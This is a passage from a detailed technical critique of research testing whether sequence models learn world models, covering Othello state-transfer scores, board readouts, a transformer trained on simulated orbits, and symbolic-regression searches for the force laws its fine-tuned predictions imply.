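| RNN | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.856 | 0.816 | 0.964 |
| LSTM | 0.786 | 0.901 | 0.864 | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| Transformer | 0.754 | 0.956 | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| Mamba | 0.816 | 0.937 | 0.888 | 0.931 | 0.952 | 0.989 |
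| Mamba-2 | 0.821 | 0.970 | 0.891 | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.995 |

Pretraining helped every architecture on every task. The transformer gained the most on Majority Tiles, from 0.754 to 0.956, even though its agreement gap shrank. Among the pretrained networks, the RNN had the widest gap, slightly wider than Mamba's, and the worst accuracy on all three tasks.

Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report that networks with better scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into one ratio and correlate it with the results on each task. The correlations with accuracy are 0.477 for Majority Tiles, 0.653 for Board Balance and 0.960 for Edge Balance, and those with the networks' loss are similar (0.462, 0.610 and 0.970). The main text defines the ratio as $\text{R-IB}/(1-\text{D-IB})$, but the caption of the transfer table gives $\text{R-IB}/\text{D-IB}$. The paper calls the correlations "unsigned",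 so it doesn't show whether they are positive or negative.

Applying the formula in the text to the published scores reproduces the sizes of the reported correlations, but the correlations with accuracy are negative, at about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. So networks with a better ratio tended to transfer worse. Much of the strongest correlation, for Edge Balance, comes from the untrained RNN. Its D-IB of 0.990 makes the denominator tiny and the ratio 22.8, while no other network's ratio is above 5. Without the untrained RNN, the Edge Balance correlation shrinks to −0.43.

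The formula in the caption does give positive correlations, between 0.70 and 0.78. But that ratio goes up when D-IB goes down, so a network scores higher if it fails to tell boards apart. A network that always gave the same answer would have an infinite ratio.

The agreement gap avoids both problems, but it hardly predicts transfer. Its correlation with accuracy is about zero for Majority Tiles, 0.06 for Board Balance and 0.32 for Edge Balance. R-IB alone correlates more strongly, at 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77. This fits the suspicion that D-IB is the weaker of the two scores here, but these correlations come from only ten data points, which are five architectures measured twice each.

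The transfer tasks are also an imperfect standard, because a network could do fairly well on Majority Tiles by tracking roughly how many discs each move flips, without knowing every square. But Vafa and colleagues chose these tasks to show that the scores matter in practice, and the scores fail that test in their own results. The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence of how useful a network will be on new tasks.

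### More fine-tuning steps and more examples

The standard test uses 100 examples and 100 fine-tuning steps. The researchers varied each number separately, for the pretrained models only.

The number of fine-tuning steps makes little difference to most of the models after the first 50. Between 50 and 500 steps, the transformer's R-IB stays between 0.70 and 0.72 and its D-IB between 0.61 and 0.63. The RNN's R-IB falls from 0.670 to 0.550 and its D-IB rises from 0.756 to 0.868, but its agreement gap stays at 21 points. The LSTM's gap is 16 points instead of 9 when fine-tuning stops after 10 steps, so longer fine-tuning can also reduce a model's apparent use of the board.

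The number of examples has a larger effect. With 10 examples, the transformer scores 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB. With 500, it scores 0.578 and 0.853. The likely reason for the low D-IB at first is that ten coin flips often come out lopsided, and a model that has seen mostly one label tends to repeat it for every input. This raises agreement for all pairs, whatever their boards. The gap largely removes this effect:

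| Architecture | Gap, 10 examples | Gap, 50 examples | Gap, 100 examples | Gap, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 10 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| LSTM | 6 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| Transformer | 11 | 17 | 16 | 22 |
| Mamba | 14 | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| Mamba-2 | 15 | 19 | 17 | 27 |

Even the best result is only a little over half of the perfect 50 points, so the models still use the board imperfectly with more examples. But the ranking changes, with the RNN falling from first at 100 examples to fourth at 500. Mamba-2 leads at 500, as it does on Majority Tiles and Board Balance. Comparing architectures at only one number of examples is therefore unreliable.

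### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that if the models don't fully rely on the board, they rely instead on the next-token partition, which groups together all boards with the same legal next moves. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting legal moves, so it may have learned to separate boards only as far as that prediction requires.

To test the idea, the researchers split D-IB into two scores. One covers pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and the other covers pairs with different legal moves. If a model groups boards by their legal moves, the first score should be lower.

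| Architecture | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

It is lower for every architecture, and the paper reports that all the differences are statistically significant. When the scores are converted to rates of agreement, the transformer's copies give the same label to 85% of pairs with the same board, 77% of pairs with different boards but the same legal moves, and 69% of pairs with different legal moves. These rates would be 100%, 100% and 50% for a model that used only the set of legal moves, and 100%, 50% and 50% for one that used the whole board.

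Legal moves matter, but they explain only a small part of the models' low D-IB. For every architecture, the score for pairs with different legal moves is within 0.001 of the overall D-IB. This is possible only if around 1% or fewer of the different-board pairs have the same legal moves. Nearly all the confusion is therefore between boards whose legal moves differ, which a bias towards the next-token partition can't explain.

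The split could also come from similarity, because boards with the same legal moves probably look more alike than other boards. A model that confuses similar boards would show the same pattern. The walk on a line of five positions has this problem too. The transformer scores 0.626 there for positions with the same legal moves and 0.710 for the rest, but the three middle positions, which share their legal moves, are also close together. The published split covers only pretrained models. If untrained networks showed the same difference, similarity would be the better explanation.

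Vafa and colleagues also took models they had pretrained on one million games and fine-tuned them to predict the full board after each move. The predicted boards often had errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The researchers describe the models as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the next moves.

A wrong board can still have the right legal moves. Suppose a row contains, in order, an empty square, an opposing disc, one of the mover's own discs, and a disc of unknown colour. The mover can play on the empty square whatever the colour of the last disc, because the new disc and the mover's existing disc would enclose the opposing one. Many squares are irrelevant in this way at any point in a game, so some wrong boards would have the right moves by chance. A useful comparison would be to put the same number of errors on random squares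 and count how often the legal moves stay the same.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) give stronger evidence that pretraining favours the squares that matter for the next move. They trained a transformer on random games and fitted linear readouts for each square. At every layer, the readouts did better on squares that affected the current legal moves than on squares that didn't, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

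Rofin and colleagues then traced which parts of the training signal had produced each feature. The error on the next move directly trains the model to represent the squares that affect that move. Two indirect signals can train it to represent the other squares. First, a square may matter several moves later, and errors on those later moves also adjust the earlier calculations, because the transformer uses their results. Second, the network uses the same weights at every step of the game, so a calculation it learns for one step also runs at the others. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, but both indirect signals were positive. The researchers conclude that the model learns these squares too, though less robustly. This supports a milder version of the next-token hypothesis, in which the model represents the whole board, but represents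 the squares that matter now more clearly.

### The board inside the network

Readouts from frozen Othello models support the same conclusion. A linear readout recovers almost every square if it labels discs as "mine" or "yours", and changing the activations along the readout's directions changes the predicted moves to match.

High readout accuracy could be misleading, because much of the board follows from who placed which disc. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that a baseline predictor that knew who had placed each disc and when, but never calculated a flip, got about 80% of squares right. On the public Othello model, a linear readout for black, white and empty reached only 74%, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model tracks flips. The linear readout for "mine", "theirs" and empty reached 99%, which is 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. So the model's activations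 contain the results of the flips in a form that is easy to read.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) had also found that a frozen model can behave as if it tracked the board. They applied the tests from the taxi experiment to two public Othello transformers. The model trained on championship games did badly, while the one trained on synthetic games did well and kept producing nearly perfect games despite forced detours. These tests check several moves ahead, so a model that tracked only the current legal moves would have failed.

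Yuan and Søgaard (2025) make a broader claim on weaker evidence in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of nearly 24 million synthetic games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar they became, rather than fitting a readout for each square. The similarities ranged from about 69% to 97%, and the models' most similar tokens were often neighbouring squares. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a board inside the models than the earlier readouts.

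Similar activations seem to be weaker evidence, at least on whether the models track the board or only the legal moves, because two models that had learned only the legal moves could also have similar activations. The comparison also used versions trained on 20,000 games, which still made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time on synthetic games. Models with such high error rates can't have a complete and reliable representation of the board, so the similarity must come at least partly from something else.

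Vafa and colleagues find support for their view in an analysis that describes an Othello model as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules instead of one general procedure. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs, so on its own it will sometimes be wrong.

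Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) extended this analysis with an automated search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with the state of every square, the last move and the flipped discs as inputs. In layer 5, the trees explained 913 of 2,048 neurons well (an R² above 0.7). To check that the rules matter, they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. Outside the central 4×4 area, the model's probability for that square fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the square legal. The drop was usually smaller, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

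A model that uses these local rules may still represent the board. According to Singh and colleagues, the earlier layers build up the board, and layers 5 and 6 use it to find legal moves. Most of the rules they found are conditions on the board's squares. Any program that checks legal moves in Othello also has to test many local patterns, and a transformer with eight layers has to test most of them at the same time.

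The two-stage account may explain how readouts can find the board even though the model scores weakly on the adaptation test. Readouts can use the middle layers, where the board is clearest. A fine-tuned model gives its answer from the last layer, after the network has turned much of the board into legal moves, and 100 examples with random labels may be too few to recover the rest. Attaching the new output to a middle layer and repeating the test would check this. If the agreement gap rose sharply, the weak scores would mostly reflect which layer the answer comes from.

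## A transformer that predicts orbits, tested for Newtonian state

In the walk and Othello tasks, many pairs of inputs share a state, but two planetary states are almost never identical. To test a model for Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues therefore needed a version of the method that measures how similar two states are.

### The simulated solar systems

The researchers generated each solar system at random. Distances are in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the average distance from Earth to the sun. An elliptical orbit's semi-major axis is half its longest diameter, and its eccentricity ranges from 0 for a circle to close to 1 for a very elongated orbit.

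| Quantity | How the researchers sampled it |
|---|---|
| Number of planets | 1 to 10, all equally likely |
| Mass of the star | 0.5 to 5 solar masses, uniform |
| Mass of each planet | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses, with every factor of ten equally likely |
| Semi-major axis | 0.3 to 42 AU, uniform |
| Eccentricity | a distribution that matches known exoplanets, with a mean of about 0.22 |

The planets' masses run from a little below Mercury's to about Jupiter's, so our solar system falls within these ranges.

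The researchers left out the planets' pull on each other because planets are so light compared with their star. Each planet then follows an exact ellipse, and the researchers found its position at any given time by solving Kepler's equation. The training data therefore fit Kepler's description as well as Newton's.

Each sequence lists the x and y coordinates of every planet at one moment, then of every planet at the next, for 1,000 observations in total. Half the sequences have one week between moments and half have six months, and a special token at the start indicates which. The training set has 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens at two coordinates per observation.

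The two intervals pose different problems. Around a star as heavy as the sun, a planet at 42 AU takes about 272 years to complete an orbit. In a ten-planet system with one-week intervals, the sequence covers 100 weeks, which is less than 1% of that orbit, so the path looks almost straight and continuing it would work as a prediction. A planet at 0.3 AU takes about 60 days to complete an orbit. With six-month intervals, it completes about three orbits between observations, so continuing its recent path would not work.

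The model is a transformer with 12 layers and 109 million parameters, trained for 25 passes over the data. The researchers divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 equal bins. The model receives coordinates as bins and predicts the next bin. Bins worked better than continuous coordinates in the researchers' tests, although *From Kepler to Newton* argues that the bins kept the model from learning a good map of space.

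### Accuracy 1, 5 and 100 steps ahead

The model's R² on held-out systems is above 0.9999, but a high score is easy to get because many planets barely move between observations. The published errors imply that repeating each planet's last position would give an R² of about 0.998 for predictions one step ahead.

Longer forecasts are more demanding. The table gives mean squared errors on 200 held-out trajectories for the transformer and two simple baselines.

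| Prediction | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position of the orbit | 7.53 × 10⁻² | 5.53 × 10⁻² | 1.39 × 10⁻¹ |
| Previous position | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.04 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ |

Vafa and colleagues give no units. The errors are far too small for squared AU, but they make sense if the researchers rescaled the coordinates so that 50 AU counts as 1. In that case, the transformer's typical error one step ahead is about 0.007 AU, or half the width of a bin. After 100 steps it is about 0.3 AU, compared with 10 AU for the previous position. The standard error of the 100-step result is almost as large as the result itself, so a few bad trajectories probably account for much of it. (The paper is inconsistent about where the forecasts start. The table's caption gives position 500 in the sequence, while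 the text gives the 50th step.)

The transformer predicts orbits very well, even far ahead. It must use more than the last position in the sequence, because the next position also depends on the planet's velocity and the star's mass.

### Similar states instead of identical ones

If every input has a different state, any assignment of outputs to inputs is a function of the state, so requiring inputs with the same state to get the same output rules nothing out.

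The continuous version of the method therefore adds a set $\mathcal{G}$ of admissible functions from states to outputs, chosen by the tester. For example, the tester can allow only functions that change gradually, so that the outputs for any two states differ by at most a constant $K$ times the distance between the states. A dataset is consistent if some admissible function of the state produces all its outputs.

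The tester then adapts the model to many consistent datasets, as before, and measures how well its outputs on one input predict its outputs on another. Vafa and colleagues call this extrapolative predictability:

$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat{m}_D(x_i)),\, \hat{m}_D(x_j)\big)\big]$$

Here $\hat{m}_D(x_i)$ is the prediction for input $x_i$ after adaptation to dataset $D$, and $\ell$ is a measure of error. The function $h$ converts the first prediction into a guess at the second, and the tester chooses the set $\mathcal{H}$ of conversions to allow. If $\mathcal{H}$ included a change of sign, for example, two inputs that always got opposite predictions would count as perfectly predictable from each other. For orbits, the researchers allowed no conversion at all and used squared error, which simplifies the formula to

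$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j)\big)^2\big]$$

The highest possible value is 0, for two inputs that get the same prediction after every adaptation.

To know what value a pair of inputs should have, the tester needs a comparison learner with access to the true state. This learner is the oracle. For each dataset, it picks the admissible function that fits the examples best:

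$$m^*_D = \text{the } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G} \text{ that minimises } \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(\phi(x_k)),\, y_k\big)$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ examples in $D$.

Replacing $\hat{m}_D$ with $m^*_D$ in the formula for predictability gives the oracle's value for the same pair, $I^*(x_i, x_j)$. The tester sorts the pairs into bins by the oracle's value and averages the model's value in each bin:

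$$\text{IB}(B) = \text{average of } \hat{I}(x_i, x_j) \text{ over the pairs with } I^*(x_i, x_j) \text{ in bin } B$$

Plotting these averages against the oracle's values gives a curve. If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, the two values match in every bin and the curve follows the 45-degree line.

The scores for the walk and Othello are a special case. When the labels are random and binary and any function of the state is allowed, an oracle given all the labels always predicts the same label for two inputs in the same state, and does so half the time for two inputs in different states. The curve then has only two points, which correspond to R-IB (respecting state) and D-IB (distinguishing state).

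### An example with three inputs

Suppose the state is a single number $u$, which is 0 for input A, 1 for input B and 4 for input C. The tester makes three datasets, whose outputs are $u$, $10 - 2u$ and $3u$. The oracle recovers each rule from the examples, so for A, B and C it predicts 0, 1 and 4 on the first dataset, 10, 8 and 2 on the second, and 0, 3 and 12 on the third.

For orbits, the researchers plotted distances between predictions rather than negative squared errors, so larger values mean less similar predictions. The oracle's predictions for A and B differ by 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2. The table compares the oracle's average distances with those of three imaginary learners.

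| Pair | Oracle | Uses the state | Uses the state but halves every prediction | Uses another feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| B and C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| A and C | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

A learner that works out the state and finds the same rules as the oracle makes the same predictions, so its distances match the oracle's and its curve lies on the 45-degree line. The learner in the last column relies on a feature that is 0 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, so it treats A and C as similar although their states are far apart. Its curve slopes down instead of up.

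A learner can use only the state and still produce a curve with the wrong slope. The learner that halves every prediction ranks the three pairs correctly, but its curve has half the correct slope. Real networks can behave this way because they often make predictions that are too close to the average when fitted to few examples. A rank correlation between the model's distances and the oracle's would distinguish this learner from one that uses the wrong feature.

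Points that fall on the 45-degree line don't prove success either. Each point averages many pairs, so distances that are too large can cancel out distances that are too small.

### Linear functions of a six-number state

The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The state has six numbers, presumably two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and one for each body's mass. Each dataset's output is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the admissible functions are linear.

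To choose the weights for a dataset, the researchers sampled 100 sequences and drew 50 random sets of six weights from a standard normal distribution. Two very different states can have similar sums, because a change in position can cancel out a change in velocity. The researchers therefore kept the set of weights whose sums best preserved the ranking of distances between pairs of states, as measured by Spearman correlation. They then picked one random observation from each sequence and labelled it with its sum.

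For the walk, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the predictions on 2,000 held-out inputs. They sorted the roughly two million pairs of inputs into 20 equally wide bins by the distance between the oracle's predictions for the two inputs.

The researchers used two oracles, one a linear map and the other a small neural network with two hidden layers of five units each. The outputs are exactly linear and contain no noise, so 100 examples are more than enough for the linear oracle to recover the weights. The network has only about 70 parameters but can also fit curved functions, so it tests whether the result depends on restricting the oracle to linear functions.

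The transformer did poorly against both oracles. Vafa and colleagues report that its predictions differed for orbits in nearly the same state and were similar for orbits in very different states. Both errors flatten the curve, because the model's distances are too large where the oracle's are small and too small where the oracle's are large. Retraining the model on systems of two bodies with similar masses gave nearly the same result.

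The paper plots the result without a summary score, so it is hard to say how far the transformer is from a learner that ignores the state completely. It also doesn't include a curve for an untrained transformer. In Othello, the untrained transformer had a wider agreement gap than the pretrained one. Without the same comparison for orbits, we can't tell from the orbit test whether pretraining moved the model towards Newtonian state or away from it.

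The oracle also has an easier task than the transformer. It receives six numbers and has to find six weights, while the transformer has to infer most of those numbers from a sequence and adjust 109 million parameters using 100 labelled points. Even a transformer that represented the state perfectly could fit an irregular function of it instead of the line. A useful control would be to pretrain the same transformer on sequences that include the velocities and masses, then fine-tune it in the same way. If that model also missed the line, the fine-tuning would be at fault, as *The Observer Effect in World Models* argues.

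### Units and coordinates

Unlike the scores for the walk and Othello, the orbit test depends on distances between states, and these change with the units.

The linear oracle's predictions for two inputs with states $s_i$ and $s_j$ differ by $|w_D \cdot (s_i - s_j)|$, where $w_D$ is the weights for dataset $D$. If the researchers had used the random weights without selecting among them, this difference would average about 0.8 times the Euclidean distance between the two states over many datasets. That distance adds up squared differences in position, velocity and mass, so the quantity with the largest numbers dominates.

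The effect is large for the sampled solar systems. The table shows how much each part of the state contributes to the variance of a typical random sum, calculated for circular orbits with the published ranges.

| Units | Position | Velocity | Star's mass | Planet's mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU, AU per year, solar masses | 98% | 2% | under 1% | about 0% |
| AU, kilometres per second, solar masses | 67% | 33% | under 1% | about 0% |
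| Metres, metres per second, kilograms | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% |
| Each number rescaled to the same spread | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |

Choosing the weights that best preserve distances makes the outputs depend even more on the dominant quantity. Vafa and colleagues don't mention rescaling the state or give its units, and both affect what a poor result means.

With units of AU and years, a learner could get nearly everything right from the planet's current coordinates, which are the last two tokens of the input. A failure would then mean that the transformer can't generalize a simple function of position to new positions, perhaps because it hasn't learned which coordinate bins are close together. It would have little to do with velocity, mass or Newton's laws.

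If all six numbers were rescaled to the same spread, the test would come closer to testing the full state. But a sixth of the variance would then come from the planet's mass, which can barely be inferred from the orbit. Even an ideal learner would miss this part, so its distances would be about 9% too small on average and it could not reach the 45-degree line. This shortfall can't explain why the transformer makes different predictions for very similar states.

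The test also depends on the choice of coordinates. For a given star, a planet's position and velocity determine the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and its place along it, and vice versa. Kepler's description, which uses these four numbers, therefore groups inputs into the same states as Newton's once the masses are included. The two differ only in which states are close together. Two planets at opposite ends of the same circular orbit, 20 AU from their star, are 40 AU apart and move in opposite directions, so their Newtonian states are very different, but only one of Kepler's numbers differs between them. A learner whose predictions varied smoothly with Kepler's numbers would probably score badly on this test, although it would have all the information in the Newtonian state except perhaps the planet's mass.

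The poor curve supports a narrower conclusion. After fine-tuning on 100 points, the transformer doesn't generalise as a simple function of positions, velocities and masses would, at least in the units the researchers used. This is still a weakness in a model meant for new physics problems, because many useful quantities are simple functions of those numbers.

However, the test cannot show whether the model has learned Newton's law of gravitation. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, the state would still consist of masses, positions and velocities, and the researchers could build the same linear datasets from it. Only a task whose answers depend on the law, such as predicting the force on a planet, can distinguish Newton's law from another law.

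## The force laws implied by the fine-tuned orbit model

Vafa and colleagues ran two experiments on forces. In one, they fine-tuned the orbit model to predict the direction and size of the force on each planet in our solar system. In the other, they fine-tuned it to predict only the size of the force across thousands of simulated systems, then searched for formulas that fit its predictions. The model failed in a different way in each experiment, and the two results support different conclusions.

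### Force arrows for the eight planets

The solar-system data consist of eight sequences, one for each planet. The researchers computed the true force at every observation and fine-tuned the model on a random 1% of these labelled points, or about ten per planet with the usual 1,000 observations per sequence. They trained for 10,000 steps to minimise squared error, tried a range of learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights), and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out points.

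The transformer still predicted the force vectors poorly. For comparison, the researchers gave the same labels, along with the true state at every point, to a nearest-neighbour oracle. For each new point, the oracle finds the two labelled points with the closest states and averages their forces. Its predictions were good even though it contains no physics, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that knows the state.

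It is tempting to read the bad arrows as a failure to learn the law of gravitation, but the task barely involves that law. The researchers divided all the forces in a sequence by the largest one. The product $G m_1 m_2$ is the same all along a planet's orbit, so it cancels, and the length of the arrow becomes

$$\left(\frac{r_{\min}}{r}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the planet's smallest distance from the sun in the sequence. Most planets have nearly circular orbits, so this length hardly changes. Over a full orbit, Earth's arrow stays between 0.94 and 1, and six of the eight planets stay at about 0.8 or more. Mars goes down to 0.69 and Mercury to 0.43. A learner that always drew an arrow of length 1 towards the sun would do well on most planets without knowing any masses or how gravity weakens with distance.

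The remainder is mostly the direction to the sun, which depends only on the planet's current position, given by the last two tokens of the input. A model that gets this wrong after about ten examples per planet has a more basic problem than not knowing Newton's law. Perhaps it never learned how its coordinate bins relate to each other in space, or perhaps fine-tuning for 10,000 steps on so few points is a bad way to bring out that knowledge.

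### Force magnitudes in simulated systems

The larger experiment does involve masses and distances. The researchers took 10,000 systems with one star and one planet each, fine-tuned the transformer on force magnitudes from 9,000 of them, and tested it on the other 1,000. They also gave it two labelled points from each test system. For the analysis, they kept the 5,000 test points whose states were most similar to those in the training data, so the model had to extrapolate as little as possible.

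The forces were not rescaled this time. If these systems were sampled from the same ranges as the pretraining data, the strongest force is about two billion times the weakest, even for circular orbits. That ratio is the product of a factor of 10,000 from the planet's mass, 10 from the star's mass, and 19,600 from the squared distance.

Such a wide range works badly with squared error, which the researchers minimised for the arrows and presumably here too. In about 0.4% of the systems (38 out of 9,000), the planet orbits within 1 AU of its star and weighs more than 10⁻⁴ solar masses. For circular orbits, these planets account for about 96% of the sum of squared forces. Fine-tuning would therefore mainly reduce the errors on these planets, while huge relative errors on all the others would barely affect the loss. Training on the logarithm of the force would have given the systems more equal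 weight.

### How the formula search works

The researchers used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits given numbers, to find out which law, if any, the predictions followed. They gave the PySR software the true values of $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ for each test point and had it search for a formula that matched the transformer's predicted forces. PySR starts with random formulas, repeatedly alters and recombines them, and favours those that fit well for their length.

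The resulting formulas combine addition, multiplication and reciprocals with sines, cosines and exponentials. The researchers limited each formula to a size of 20, where each variable, constant and operation normally counts as one. Newton's law has a size of about 10. Because a random search can get stuck, the researchers ran it three times from new starting points, for 100 iterations each. They used a loss function with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

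PySR's only inputs were the two masses and the distance. If the transformer's predictions depended on the planet's speed or the time between observations, no formula in the search could express that. The search would then return an odd formula even if the predictions followed a simple rule in other variables.

The researchers repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems, calling each sample a galaxy. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time, but produced five different formulas from the transformer's predictions.

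| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | Behaviour over the sampled ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2 r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ | Tends to rise with distance and fall with the star's mass |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | Constant at 0.5403 |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ | Jumps between 0.54 and 1 with tiny changes in the planet's mass |
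| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ | Jumps between −1 and 1 with tiny changes in the planet's mass |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | Oscillates between 0.54 and 1 about 47 times as the star's mass grows |

In the last column, $m_1$ is the planet's mass and $m_2$ is the star's, as *The Observer Effect in World Models* defines them when it reproduces the formula for sample 1. The column is also based on the pretraining mass ranges, which are at most 0.001 solar masses for planets and 0.5 to 5 solar masses for stars.

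With those ranges, the formula for sample 2 is nearly constant. The inner term $2.19\,m_1$ is never more than 0.00219, so its cosine is within a few millionths of 1, and the outer cosine is about 0.5403. The formula gives the heaviest and lightest planets the same force to about four parts in a million. Swapping the two masses wouldn't help much, because the formula for sample 5 would then be nearly constant instead, at 0.86.

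The formula for sample 1 reverses the effect of both its variables. Around a star of one solar mass, its first factor grows about fourfold between 0.3 and 42 AU, whereas Newton's force shrinks by a factor of 19,600. The sine term multiplies that factor by between 0.45 and 2.45. It also oscillates ever faster, without limit, as the distance approaches any of the 13 values between 0.3 and 42 AU where the inner sine passes through zero.

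In sample 4, adding the constant 8569.2 inside the sine has the same effect as adding 5.22, because a sine repeats every $2\pi$. The formula also gives negative values about half the time, although the size of a force cannot be negative. Only the formulas for samples 1 and 4 involve distance, and none of the five contains both masses.

### Five laws, or a search run on poor predictions?

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. In a thread about the paper, Vafa (2025) described the search as recovering different laws for different galaxies. The comparison with the oracle gives this conclusion some support, because it shows that the search is stable when the predictions are accurate.

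There is a simpler explanation, however. According to the main text, the researchers applied one fine-tuned model to all five samples. Such a model is a single fixed function of the input sequence. If the samples are random draws from the same population, they differ only by chance, and the model has no reason to switch laws between them. A formula that described its predictions well in one sample should also work in the others. Getting five unrelated formulas suggests that no short formula in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ fits the predictions well, so small accidents in the sample or the search decide which one comes out on top. (The caption to the formulas instead describes a transformer fine-tuned to different samples. In that case, the differences could also come from the separate fine-tuning runs.)

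For a planet of 10⁻⁵ solar masses, changing the mass by less than 0.01% takes the formula for sample 3 through its entire range of values, and the formula for sample 4 is just as sensitive. The transformer never receives the planet's mass as an input and can't infer it that precisely, so these formulas can't describe how it computes forces. PySR was probably fitting noise. The constant it returned for sample 2 suggests that it found little there to fit.

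PySR itself also tends to produce nested sines. *The Observer Effect in World Models* reports them even among the formulas PySR found for far more accurate predictions, which came from a linear readout of the frozen model.

The paper doesn't report how well each formula fits. One could easily check how much of the variation in the transformer's predictions each formula explains, both on new systems from its own sample and on the other four samples. If each formula fit its own sample well and the others badly, the model would really be using several laws. If all five fit badly everywhere, they would add nothing to the finding that the predictions are poor. Repeating the search on one sample with different random seeds would show how much of the variation among formulas comes from PySR alone.

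### A light planet's path doesn't reveal its mass

A more fundamental objection is that the sequences don't contain enough information to determine the force. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, $G m_2 / r^2$, so the star's mass and the planet's starting position and velocity determine the whole path. If two planets of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ solar masses start at the same place with the same velocity around the same star, their sequences of positions are identical, but the force on the heavier planet is 10,000 times as large. No function of the positions can therefore get both forces right.

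The cancellation is only approximate, because the planet also pulls on the star. The exact acceleration of one body relative to the other has $m_1 + m_2$ in place of $m_2$. With the sampled masses, this changes the acceleration by at most 0.2%. Even a perfect measurement of that acceleration would give only the sum of the masses, not the planet's mass.

The path reveals the planet's acceleration, which is the force per unit of its mass, but not the full force. *From Kepler to Newton* avoids this problem by looking for acceleration in its models instead of force. The best a learner can do with the path alone is to multiply the acceleration by the average planet mass, which is about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ solar masses for the sampled range. For circular orbits, even this estimate would have an R² of only about 0.21. Low accuracy on force magnitudes is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a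 model lacks a world model.

But a formula search on this ideal learner's predictions would still return $m_2/r^2$, which is Newton's law without the planet's mass. Missing information can therefore explain why $m_1$ is absent from a formula or appears only as noise, but not why none of the five formulas has a force that grows with the star's mass and falls with the square of the distance.

### Two labelled points from each test system

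The labelled points in the test systems provide the missing information, at least in principle. Suppose a learner knows that the force on a planet was $F_a$ when the planet was at distance $r_a$. Newton's law then gives the force at any other distance $r$ on the same orbit:

$$F(r) = F_a\left(\frac{r_a}{r}\right)^2$$

The masses and $G$ no longer appear, so a Newtonian learner needs only one label per system and could use the second as a check.

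Prompted language models, which Vafa and colleagues also tested, have the known forces in their input and can refer to them directly, but the fine-tuned transformer gets them only through small changes to its weights. To use them, it has to memorise something like a mass for each of 1,000 test systems, from two examples each, and then recall it when it receives another part of the same trajectory. It could therefore fail the test through poor memory even if it had learned the law of gravity perfectly.

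A model could also predict forces roughly correctly without understanding gravity, by memorising one labelled force per system and repeating it for every other point in that system. At the average eccentricity of about 0.22, the force on a planet varies by only a factor of 2.4 over its orbit, while forces in different systems can differ by a factor of billions. A formula search on these predictions would probably find something close to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, because the memorised labels obey that law.

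The oracle is this type of learner. It averages the forces at the two nearest labelled points, and the researchers tested it on points chosen for their similarity to the training states, where averaging works best. An ordinary distance between states would also almost ignore the planet's mass, which is at most 0.001, while positions run to tens of AU. The oracle's predictions still led to the correct law, so either the researchers rescaled the state or the nearest labelled points mostly came from the same system as the test point. In the second case, the oracle was copying forces that had already been calculated with the right mass.

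The two labels make the force predictable, but they also make much of the task depend on memory. The transformer's failure shows that it did not store and reuse the labels well. With unscaled forces, fine-tuning would have done little to train it to do so for most systems.

### Retraining on bodies of comparable mass

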